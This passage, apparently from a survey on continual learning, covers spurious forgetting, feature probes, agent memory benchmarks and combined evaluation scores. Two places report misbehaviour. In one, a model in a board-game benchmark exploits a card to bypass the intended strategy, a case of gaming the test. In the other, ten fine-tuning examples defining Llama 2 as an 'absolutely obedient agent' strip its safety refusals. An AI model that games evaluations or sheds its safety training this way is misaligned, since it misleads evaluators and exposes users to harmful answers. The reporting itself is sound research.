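| Slow learner | 80 | 75 | 70 | 45 | 20 | 0.48 |
| Poor learner | 80 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 0.05 |

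The measure correctly separates the first two learners, which start and finish at the same error. But it gives the poor learner the best score, because that learner makes its tiny improvement immediately. The same may have happened with EWC. On one CIFAR-100 sequence, EWC had among the best per-shot plasticity on future tasks, even though its accuracy on those tasks after ten examples was declining. Per-shot plasticity is therefore useful only alongside the accuracy the network reaches.

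These experiments did not include the class-incremental setting, where forgetting is usually worst. But there is strong evidence that knowledge in language models can survive a large fall in accuracy. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, and then on questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 training steps.

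To find out what the model still knew, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the second half was nearly 100 per cent for copies taken during those first 150 steps, and 96 per cent for copies taken at the end of training on the new people. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, and one invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the model must have kept the facts. They call this spurious forgetting, and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task.

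They found a similar effect in a safety-trained chat model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Training it on ten examples that redefined it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero. Then training it on refusals to ten harmful requests brought the score back to about 99 per cent.

A model can sometimes recover old answers without seeing the old examples again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two groups of invented people whose attributes had different sets of possible answers. For example, each group's home towns came from a different list of cities. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's sets. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.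 Unlike the recovery in the stability gap with replay, this one cannot have come from relearning old examples, because the model saw none.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse by splitting the change in the model's output scores for each old fact into two parts:

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0) = c(t)+v_a(t)$$

The first part, c(t), is the average change for all the first group's facts about the same attribute. The second, vₐ(t), is specific to fact a. Early training pushed all the scores towards the second list of answers, which hid the old facts without erasing the differences between them. Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The collapse was therefore a loss of access, and only the slow decline reflected damage to individual facts.

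Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. After the model was trained on invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed and recovered in the same way. After it was trained on real products and their manufacturers, its recall never recovered. But when they removed the single strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix, most of the old facts came back. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So a fall in accuracy can be mostly a loss of access even when further training never reverses it, at least in the one pretrained model they studied.

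### Whether the features survive

An image classifier's last layer turns features into an answer. If training shuffled the features without changing that layer, accuracy would collapse even though the network had lost no information. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* to explain why they test the features separately. Like Chen and colleagues, they train a temporary classifier, called a linear probe, but they use data from the old task instead of new ones.

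They trained networks on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, and gave the networks each image's task label at test time. The table shows accuracy on the first task, in per cent.

| Method | When first learned | After ten tasks | After ten tasks, with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Naive fine-tuning, wider network | 83.3 | 21.2 | 70.5 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

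With naive fine-tuning, the probe recovered 44 of the 61 points of accuracy the network lost. Replay's lead was also only 11 points when measured with the probe, compared with about 40 on the ordinary test. A wider network had almost no benefit on the ordinary test but gained nearly 6 points on the probe. Davari and colleagues conclude that features are often forgotten much less than accuracy suggests.

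A probe can succeed for another reason, however. It trains on all the old task's data, and features that the network learned from other tasks may be good enough to separate the old classes. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore compare the later loss with what the network gained by training on the task:

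$$\text{Relative forgetting} = \frac{a_{\text{after}}-a_{\text{later}}}{a_{\text{after}}-a_{\text{before}}}$$

The a terms are accuracy on a task before the network trains on it, just afterwards, and later in the sequence. The formula gives the share of the gain that was later lost. Suppose a probe scores 55 per cent before the network trains on a task, 70 just afterwards and 56 later. The network gained 15 points and then lost 14, which is 93 per cent of the gain.

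Hess and colleagues applied this measure to a sequence of five-class tasks from MiniImagenet. Except on the first few tasks, the features lost almost all their gain, as the network's ordinary answers did. The exceptions matter for the CIFAR-100 results because the figures in the table are for the first task.

To find out what had survived from the early tasks, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. By the end, a probe for the missing task did almost as well on this network as on the one that had trained on it, so the surviving knowledge was mostly knowledge that other tasks could also supply. They also tested features on an unseen task. Combining the features of copies saved after each task worked much better than using the final network's features alone, which meant that forgetting had also slowed the growth of generally useful features.

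*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) also finds that knowledge persists, but it accepts that a successful probe does not prove this, and it adds other tests. Both sides of this dispute could be right, because they address different questions. The probe shows how well a developer who still has the old data could do by retraining the last layer. To find out how much of that accuracy depends on having learned the old task, researchers need to compare the network with one that never learned it. The biographies don't have this problem, because the missing answers could not be worked out from facts about other people.

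Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe how individual features can deteriorate. They represent each feature as a vector φ, whose direction identifies the feature and whose length gives its strength. Features that point in similar directions interfere with one another, and a feature's allocated capacity measures how distinct it remains:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i^\top\phi_j)^2}$$

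A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. If two features of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If one of them shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. Later layers cannot undo this loss, but if a feature rotates or changes length without losing capacity, retraining the layers that use it can restore performance.

In a toy model where tasks shared some features, the average relative loss was 0.26 in ordinary accuracy and 0.12 in probe accuracy, so about half of the apparent forgetting was recoverable. In another case, a new task strengthened the same features that the old tasks used. Accuracy still fell because the old last layer misclassified the stronger signals, but probe accuracy hardly changed.

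Masip and colleagues then studied a small vision Transformer trained on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They used a separate network to find the Transformer's features and track them from task to task. When they rebuilt the old classifiers from the tracked features, accuracy recovered on the first task but only slightly on the others, probably because important features had faded. The first pair, dogs and trucks, seems to have shared features with the second, cats and cars. This fits the finding that the knowledge a network keeps is often knowledge it also learns from another task. The experiment was small and the method only approximates a network's features, so the evidence is preliminary.

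### When nobody retrains the model

People usually use a model as it is, without retraining it. Ten examples were enough to restore the chat model's refusals, but before that, anyone who sent it a harmful request would probably have got a harmful answer.

Relearning also requires someone to notice the failure, supply old examples with correct answers and change the model. Inamdar and colleagues needed no more than ten examples at a time. However, Zheng and colleagues retrained on half of the old questions, and Davari and colleagues used the old task's full training set. A company that has deleted its old data may be unable to repeat the last two procedures.

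Restoring one task may not restore the others. Inamdar and colleagues adapted the saved network separately for each task, so their results do not show whether one network could recover all its old tasks at once. A service that receives questions from twenty tasks in no particular order would need either one network that can handle all of them, or a separate version of the model for each task and a way to tell which task a question belongs to.

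Developers still benefit from knowing that knowledge is recoverable, because a repair with ten examples takes far less data and compute than training on the old task again. Anyone who claims that a method forgets little after retraining should therefore report how many old examples and training steps the retraining took, and what the model scored before retraining.

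## Is a language-model agent learning, or was it strong from the start?

A score alone does not prove that a system has learned or lost knowledge. High scores are especially hard to interpret for language-model agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a database, over many steps to finish a job. An agent that does well on forty jobs in a row may have learned from the early ones, or its model may have known enough from the start.

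### Where an agent keeps its experience

An agent can keep experience in its context, in an external memory or in its weights. The context is the text the model reads before each response. The simplest approach is to keep the whole history of earlier jobs in the context, but its length is limited, and a system that reaches the limit must drop or summarise some of the text. An external memory holds notes, rules or records outside the model, and the system copies some of them into the context when it needs them. Storing experience in the weights requires further training.

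*Continual Learning Exam* describes all three with one formula, in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026)'s notation:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the agent stores outside them, e for new experience, and U for the rule that updates the agent. If the model is frozen, U changes only s.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that a model can improve one answer by searching or by sampling many attempts, but that this usually leaves the system unchanged. Extra computation on a single problem is therefore not continual learning. Storing experience and using it well may also need different methods. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares updating an agent's context with updating its weights, and its findings suggest that reinforcement learning can refine how an agent uses stored experience.

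### Remembering without improving

Many tests of agent memory consist of questions about earlier conversations. An agent can answer them all and still not use what it remembers. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent playing a game about a haunted inn. The agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests but did not plan ahead, so a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. A recall test on the rules would not have revealed this failure.

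Total reward has a different weakness, because a strong model can score well without using its experience. *Continual Learning Exam* contains 120 tasks, each made up of five professional assignments that the agent must pass in order. Agents keep their notes and skills from one task to the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in the coding agent Claude Code, passed 42.2 per cent of the assignments with one attempt at each, and 47.7 per cent when it got feedback after a failure and could try once more. Neither figure shows how much its work on earlier tasks helped. The paper says measuring this would take a matched run in which the agent's stored knowledge is reset before every task.

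### Six domains, with and without experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) centres on that kind of comparison. Each system (a model plus its way of retaining experience) works through a sequence of related problems, called instances, once with its experience carried forward and once with a reset before every instance. The benchmark has 301 instances in six domains.

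| Domain | Instances | Job | What experience can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Report the occupied parts of a radio band | Which silent channels were active earlier |
| Software | 19 | Fix bugs in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Epidemiology | 20 | Estimate survival from five biased studies | Which traits affect survival in all the studies |
| Databases | 40 | Answer questions about an unfamiliar database | How the database stores its data |
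| Poker | 120 | Play opponents with fixed strategies | Each opponent's weaknesses |
| Sales | 12 | Forecast demand for furniture | Growth rates and the effects of price |

A domain had to meet three criteria. Systems had to start well below the maximum score, with a gap that general training alone could not close. The instances had to share some hidden structure that would help with later ones. A system also had to be able to work out that structure from earlier instances, for example through error messages or test results. Two or three experts in each domain then checked that the work was realistic and that experience should improve performance.

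The software domain seems to fit these criteria least well. Its bugs come from SWE-bench, an existing benchmark built from public code, which the models may have seen during training.

### A database that changes halfway

In the database domain, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. Table and column names are obscure, and the conventions differ between product groups. Electronics prices are in whole cents, for instance, while the other two groups use dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. If its answer is correct, the reward is

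$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{queries used}}{15}$$

A wrong answer earns zero.

One question is how many Electronics reviews come from verified purchases. An agent that already knows the table is called "g2_reviews" and the column "vrf" can answer with one query and earn a reward of 0.93, while an agent that needs three queries earns 0.80.

After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices but keeps the old one, so a query that worked before the change still runs but returns an out-of-date price. In another product group, an old table gets a new name and loses some rows, and a new table replaces it. Experience can now do harm, because an agent that trusts its notes may give a wrong answer where a reset agent would have looked at the new tables. Asawa and colleagues found that the systems often held on to early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback. A measure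 that rewarded agents only for retaining old facts would favour this behaviour.

### Reward, gain and normalised gain

Gain on instance t is the difference between the two runs:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{experience}} - r_t^{\text{reset}}$$

Easy questions and ability that the model had from the start raise both rewards, so their effects largely cancel out.

Gain still depends on how much room a system had to improve. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the average gain by the distance between the system's reset score and the highest possible reward:

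$$\text{Normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r^{\text{experience}} - \bar r^{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{reset}}}$$

This is the same correction that Wołczyk and colleagues used for forward transfer. Normalised reward has a similar formula, but its baseline is the same for every system, namely the score of GPT-5.4 when reset before each instance:

$$\text{Normalised reward} = \frac{\bar r^{\text{experience}} - r_{\text{reference}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{reference}}}$$

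Take two invented systems on a task with a maximum reward of 1, and suppose the reference score is 0.50.

| | Reset | With experience | Gain | Normalised gain | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 25% | 10% |
| System Y | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 10% | 46% |

X used experience to close a quarter of its gap to a perfect score, while Y closed a tenth of its own. Y is still the better system to use on this task. Ranking the systems by reward alone or gain alone would not show both that Y performs well and that it learned little.

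### What the systems gained

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems. Full context gives the model the entire history, while the notepad system has the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each instance. Claude Code keeps one continuous conversation and compresses it as it grows. The table shows eight of the systems, with 95 per cent confidence intervals and the cost of one run through all six domains.

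| System | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| Full context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Full context, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
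| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| Full context, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 7.6 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |

Full context with Sonnet 4.6 came first on both measures. ACE cost more than any other system, but gained about half as much as Gemini 3 Flash with full context, which cost an eighth of the price. (GPT-5.4 with full context has the same reward and gain because its own reset score is the reference.)

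With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad cost about as much as full context, but its gain was 7 points lower and its reward 19 points lower. Much of the difference in reward comes from epidemiology. Applying the formulas to the published totals gives a normalised reward in that domain of about −79 per cent for the notepad and −10 per cent for full context. Across the other five domains, the notepad averages about 20 per cent and full context about 29 per cent.

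In epidemiology, the notepad system had the highest gain but the lowest reward of all twelve systems. Even with its notes, its estimates were worse than if it had given every patient group its study's average survival. Its estimates after a reset were worse still, so the improvement looked large. A high gain can therefore mean that a system partly recovered from a very poor start.

The notepad hurt performance in poker. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) when reset before every hand, but 115 when it kept its notes. Five of the twelve systems had negative gains in poker. Sales accounts for nearly half of the leading system's overall gain, although it has only 12 instances.

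### Which rankings are settled

The five highest gains range from 19.5 to 25.4 per cent, but their confidence intervals all overlap, so their order is uncertain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context does better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the results support this for ACE but not for Mem0, whose gain was almost identical to that of full context. Mem0's reward was 5 points lower than full context's, but this difference is also within the margin of error.

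The intervals for gain are also too narrow. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with experience but only once with resets, and the intervals leave out any random variation in the reset score. If single runs of both kinds vary equally, with variance σ², the variance of the gain is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{5} + \sigma^2 = 6 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{5}$$

The margins should then be √6, or about 2.4, times as wide, though that may be too wide in domains where reset scores hardly vary. Full context's 7-point lead in gain over the notepad would then be uncertain, but its 17-point lead over ACE would still be clear. The finding that the notepad earns less reward would still hold, because it does not depend on the notepad's reset score.

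### Splitting gain into stability and plasticity

Asawa and colleagues also divide gain into two parts. They split each sequence into variants, which are stretches of instances with common properties, such as the 20 database questions before the change. The first instance of a variant shows whether old experience helps before the system has received any feedback on the new conditions. They call gain on these instances stability. Gain on all other instances is plasticity. For either group S, its share of normalised gain is

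$$\hat g_S = f_S\,\frac{\bar r_S^{\text{experience}} - \bar r_S^{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{reset}}}$$

where f is the fraction of all instances in the group. The two shares add up to the normalised gain.

In the database domain, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability. Suppose an agent scores 0.40 on every question when reset. With experience, it scores 0.40 on question 1, 0.20 on question 21 because its notes are out of date, and 0.60 on the other 38. Its plasticity is 31.7 per cent and its stability is −0.8 per cent, for a total of 30.8 per cent. Its score on question 21 is half of what it would have been after a reset, but this hardly affects the total because it is one question out of 40. A small stability term may therefore mean only that a sequence has few changes, so comparing its size directly with plasticity would be misleading.

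Stability also means something slightly different here than it does for image classifiers, where it refers to performance on old tasks. The first question after the change tests whether old knowledge helps with something new, which is closer to forward transfer. Poker tests retention more directly, because two opponents return after an absence.

The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stable learning, while full context and Claude Code were the most plastic. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full context had almost no stability. In the sales domain, one agent overreacted to recent feedback. After deciding that it had overestimated New York sales, it forecast that demand for a king-size bed frame would stay at about 230 a year. A year later, it decided it had underestimated sales and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years.

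### Newer models

The benchmark's sequences have between 12 and 120 instances, far fewer than an agent might handle over months of work. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights, so the results cannot show whether experience is better stored in weights or in context. The models are also out of date. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems, although the site had results for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks. The leaderboard lists a reward of 13.2 per cent instead of 3.5 for the notepad with Sonnet 4.6, but the same gain and cost, so it probably scales or combines the domain scores differently.

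Epoch AI, a research group, tested newer models by having them play an obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers, many times while taking notes. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored their predecessors only because they started higher, and that their scores stayed roughly flat over repeated games.

Epoch AI later added a comparison with shorter runs. Its learning score is the best result from the last two games of a long run, usually ten games, minus the best result from a separate two-game run. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, these scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero at the end of July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 of the game's 21 objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 or 3. The July results are therefore a poor guide to what agents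 can learn now. Agents can also learn between the two games of the shorter run, so the score may slightly understate the benefit of experience.

Total scores in the same game also rose because GPT-6 Astra found a way to exploit one card and bypass much of the strategy. Epoch AI then banned the card.

*Learn2Play Bench* uses 20 new text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Among eleven models, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most between the early and late rounds, by 25.2 points compared with 23.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. With only three trials per game, that 2.2-point difference could be chance.

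Improvement within a run could also come from changes in difficulty, so it needs to be compared with runs without memory. When Li, Qiu and colleagues discarded all experience between rounds, Kimi K3 improved by only 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5 got 5.1 points worse. With complete records of earlier rounds, the models improved by 16.9 and 11.4 points respectively. Complete records worked better than every summarising method for Kimi K3, but not for Opus 5, so the best form of memory seems to depend on the model.

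### What other agent benchmarks measure

LifelongAgentBench gives agents linked tasks in databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs, and measures whether skills carry over. Asawa and colleagues object that it defines the skills in advance, so agents do not have to discover any hidden structure. SWE-Bench-CL, which covers only coding, arranges software bugs from the same project in sequence. Asawa and colleagues consider it the closest to their own benchmark, but say its solved-or-unsolved score is saturated.

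Asawa and colleagues group MemoryBench with tests of recall over long conversations, while Li, Qiu and colleagues say it studies learning from accumulated user feedback. A high score should therefore not count as evidence of learning until it is clear which ability produced it.

Putting tasks in order is not enough to make a good test. *AgentCL* criticises recent benchmarks for "naive task streams" with little analysis of how the tasks are related. *ContinualSkillBench* uses 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains, ordered by difficulty and by chances to reuse skills. Working through them in sequence generally helped, but the benefit varied widely between models and domains.

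### Why experience helped

A positive gain shows that keeping experience helped, but not which part of it helped. The agent may have learned something about the problem, or it may only have saved time by reusing code. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, studied this with sequences of machine-learning problems, usually allowing 30 minutes for each. They compared five agents that kept their conversation and files with the same agents starting afresh.

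All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience than when they started fresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, their best solutions were on average 24.0 points ahead of those from the fresh starts, but by the deadline the lead was only 1.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points ahead, while the other four agents finished within a point of their fresh-start results. Testing only at the deadline would have missed most of the benefit, just as testing only at the end of each task misses the stability gap.

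The early lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner or from starting with a better one. When Qin and colleagues measured only the improvement after that first solution, the lead disappeared for every agent.

The next experiment tested whether the content of an agent's notes mattered. Four agents began a fresh session for each problem in a sequence about energy forecasting. They received their notes from earlier problems in the sequence, notes from an unrelated sequence, or no notes. Three of the agents produced first solutions that were 2.6 to 5.9 points better with relevant notes than with unrelated ones, but they searched less efficiently. Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated notes improved the final result by about the same amount compared with no notes. The usual comparison with a reset agent would have made that improvement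 look like the result of learning about forecasting.

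## Should the measures be combined into one score?

Each measure added so far can change which method looks best. A method may rank first on accuracy, third on forgetting and last on memory, but a developer still has to choose one method. Combining the measures into a single score gives an overall ranking, but it requires deciding how much each measure counts.

### Seven criteria and a weighted sum

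Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, objected to the field's "almost exclusive focus on forgetting". They argued that a system in real use also has to be accurate at every stage, transfer what it knows, and stay within limits on memory and computation. They proposed scoring each method from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, with higher values better, and ranking methods by a weighted sum of the scores. The approach comes from multi-attribute value theory, which is used in decision analysis to compare options that differ in several ways.

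Four criteria come from the accuracy matrix. Accuracy is the mean of every entry on or below the diagonal. Remembering is 1 minus the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks, measured after every task, not only at the end. If earlier tasks improve on average, remembering is 1 and the gain is counted separately as positive backward transfer, the third criterion. Forward transfer is the mean of the entries above the diagonal. Unlike Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues do not subtract an untrained network's accuracy, because doing so could make the result negative. Learner A's forward transfer is 15.7 per cent by this formula and 7.5 by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's.

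The other three measure resources. Model size efficiency compares the model's memory after the first task with its memory after each of the N tasks, so a model that never grows scores 1:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathrm{Mem}(\theta_1)}{\mathrm{Mem}(\theta_i)}\right)$$

Sample storage efficiency compares the stored examples Mᵢ with D, all the training data in the sequence. A method that stores nothing scores 1:

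$$\mathrm{SSS} = 1-\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathrm{Mem}(M_i)}{\mathrm{Mem}(D)}\right)$$

Computational efficiency compares the operations in one forward and backward pass through a task's data with the operations the method actually uses to learn the task:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Ops}_{\text{one pass}}(i)}{\mathrm{Ops}_{\text{used}}(i)}\right)$$

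With ε set to 1, a method that makes ten ordinary passes scores 0.1. Researchers can raise ε to spread out values that would otherwise cluster near zero.

The CL score is the sum of the seven criteria cᵢ, each multiplied by a weight, where the weights add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{CL}_{\text{score}} = \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i c_i$$

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tested five methods on CIFAR-100, split into ten groups of ten classes. LwF uses distillation, and SI (synaptic intelligence) uses a penalty like EWC's. The last two columns give the CL score with equal weights and with 40 per cent of the weight on accuracy.

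| Method | Accuracy | Remembering | Model size | Storage | Computation | Equal weights | Accuracy-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 0.3825 | 0.6664 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.4492 | 0.5140 | 0.5529 |
| Joint training after every task | 0.7225 | 1.0000 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.1496 | 0.5128 | 0.6223 |
| EWC | 0.5940 | 0.9821 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.3495 | 0.4894 | 0.6449 |
| LwF | 0.5278 | 0.9667 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.4429 | 0.5768 | 0.6554 |
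| SI | 0.5795 | 0.9620 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.3613 | 0.4861 | 0.6372 |

When the criteria are weighted equally, naive fine-tuning scores higher than EWC, although EWC is 21 points more accurate and forgets far less. EWC loses because it scores only 0.40 on model size. The formula gives that score if the model's memory triples after the first task, (1 + 9 × ⅓)/10, which fits a method that stores an old value and an importance for every network weight. EWC is therefore 0.60 behind on model size, more than its combined lead of 0.53 in accuracy and remembering. On a server, tripling the memory of a small network would hardly matter.

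Naive fine-tuning also scores slightly higher than joint training, which has nearly twice its accuracy. The lead of 0.0012 is smaller than the typical spread between runs, and it depends on ε. Halving ε would halve every method's computational efficiency and put joint training ahead, 0.502 to 0.482. Forward transfer was 0.1 for all five methods, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes, so it added the same 0.014 to every total.

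A network that learns nothing would score higher than all of them. If it makes one pass through each task without changing its weights, its accuracy and forward transfer are 0.1, its positive backward transfer is zero, and it scores 1 on remembering, model size, storage and computation. Weighting the seven measures equally gives a total of 4.2/7, or 0.60.

Giving accuracy more weight corrects this. Under the accuracy-heavy weights, the same network would score 0.545 and come last, and EWC moves well ahead of naive fine-tuning. A smaller increase would also put EWC ahead, since it overtakes naive fine-tuning once accuracy has 23 per cent of the weight and the other six criteria share the rest equally. Accuracy has 14 per cent when all seven are weighted equally.

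The ranking can change even when the weight on accuracy stays the same. The paper gives two conflicting sets of weights under the same name for its accuracy-heavy scores, both with 0.4 on accuracy. The set printed beside the scores, which reproduces them, includes 0.05 for model size, 0.2 for storage and 0.1 for computation. The set in the text gives each of these three resources 0.1. Joint training is fourth in the published scores, but under the weights in the text it would come first with 0.527, ahead of LwF with 0.509.

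Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues call the score optional. They consider it most meaningful when a research community agrees on the criteria or an application makes the weights clear. Some later software uses their criteria without summing them. Continuum, a library for continual learning experiments, lists their accuracy, remembering and positive backward transfer as separate metrics and has no CL score. The *Metrics* documentation for pyCLAD, an anomaly detection library, also describes separate measures calculated from the accuracy matrix.

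### NetScore and Energy NetScore

A weighted sum requires every measure to fit between 0 and 1. NetScore avoids this by dividing accuracy by the resources used. Trinci and colleagues trace it to a simple ratio of accuracy to parameters, which Wong extended to include the operations needed for a prediction. Harun and colleagues adapted it for their comparison of continual learners on ImageNet-1K:

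$$\Omega = 20\log\left(\frac{a^2}{p^{0.125}\,u^{0.125}\,m^{0.125}}\right)$$

Here a is the final top-5 accuracy in per cent, p the number of parameters, u the number of updates and m the memory and storage. Trinci and colleagues replaced the three resources with E, the energy used in kilowatt-hours, and called the result Energy NetScore:

$$\Omega_E = 20\log\left(\frac{A^2}{E^{0.125}}\right)$$

The two scores have different scales, although both formulas contain the same "log". WA has a published NetScore of 28.80. Its ImageNet-1K results give this figure with the natural logarithm and raw units, meaning single parameters, single updates and bytes:

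$$20\left[2\ln 81.10 - 0.125\left(\ln 11{,}680{,}000 + \ln 133{,}230{,}000 + \ln 22{,}320{,}000{,}000\right)\right] = 28.80$$

Counting in millions and gigabytes would raise the score to 149.7. Joint training's Energy NetScore on CIFAR-100 is 76.73, which requires logarithms to base ten:

$$20\left(2\log_{10} 92.45 - 0.125\log_{10} 5.80\right) = 20\,(3.9318 - 0.0954) = 76.73$$

The natural logarithm would give 176.7. These choices don't change how methods rank within either paper, but they make comparing scores between the two papers meaningless.

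The exponents do affect the order, because they set the exchange rate between accuracy and resources. Cutting energy to a tenth raises the score as much as multiplying accuracy by

$$10^{0.125/2} = 1.155$$

A tenfold energy saving therefore counts as much as a relative rise in accuracy of about 15 per cent, for example from 40 to 46 per cent or from 80 to 92. If a method's accuracy is already above 86.6 per cent, no improvement in accuracy could make up for using ten times the energy, because the same relative rise would take it past 100. Harun and colleagues chose 0.125 to keep the scores from being negative, and Trinci and colleagues adopted the same value; neither group based its choice on the cost of errors or electricity.

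SimpleCIL shows the effect. It averages a pretrained network's features for each class and compares new images with these averages, without any training. On CIFAR-100 it reached 76.12 per cent accuracy and used 0.02 kWh. Its Energy NetScore of 79.53 is second only to RanPAC's 80.60. Joint training is 16 points more accurate but has a much lower NetScore, and even with perfect accuracy it would score only 78.09.

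The score also depends on which energy it includes. On ImageNet-R, Trinci and colleagues added the energy for answering 10,000 requests after each task. This lowered SimpleCIL's score by 2.5 points and EASE's by about one, but RanPAC still had the highest score.

Storage can decide a NetScore ranking. WA scores 28.80 and a single run of joint training scores 27.53, although WA is 8 points less accurate and needs more updates. WA gains 5.4 points from its smaller storage, while joint training gains 3.8 from its higher accuracy and 0.4 from its fewer updates. This ranking might suit a small device, but it would mislead a company with plenty of cheap disk space.

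### When a single score makes sense

A combined score puts methods in a single order, which is necessary for a league table and for an automatic search for good settings, where the better of two runs has to be chosen. An explicit formula also lets readers see and criticize the trade-off between measures. Anyone who thinks the CL score gives model size too much weight can change the weight and recalculate.

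The case for a single score is strongest for one known application, where the weights can come from real costs. Suppose a factory is choosing between RanPAC and joint training repeated after every task, and would get the same accuracies as on CIFAR-100, 90.69 and 92.45 per cent. Each wrong answer costs 5 cents, and electricity costs 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Joint training uses 5.68 kWh more, which costs $1.42, but avoids 17.6 errors per 1,000 predictions, which saves 88 cents. Joint training becomes cheaper after about 1,600 predictions, although its Energy NetScore is almost 4 points lower.

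Hard limits fit poorly into a weighted score. If a device's battery cannot supply the energy for joint training, extra accuracy does not make joint training possible, but a weighted score would still let accuracy offset the energy use. It is simpler to discard the methods that exceed the limit and rank the rest.

### The CLEVA-Compass

Published comparisons usually have to serve readers with many different applications. *CLEVA-Compass* (Mundt, Lang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes a precise list of what every continual learner should achieve the wrong goal. It proposes a chart that shows what an experiment involved and what its authors reported.

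The centre of the chart is a star plot of the set-up. Its axes show, for example, whether the method learns online, stores old examples, uses several models, knows the task boundaries or may meet unknown classes. A mark on the inner circle means the method handles that element with supervision, and a mark on the outer circle means it does so without supervision.

Around the star is a ring of fifteen items that a paper may report:

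- data per task, task order, results for each task and optimisation steps
- generated data, stored data, parameters and memory
- computing time, multiply-accumulate operations and communication between machines
- forgetting, forward transfer, backward transfer and the share of unknown or corrupted data

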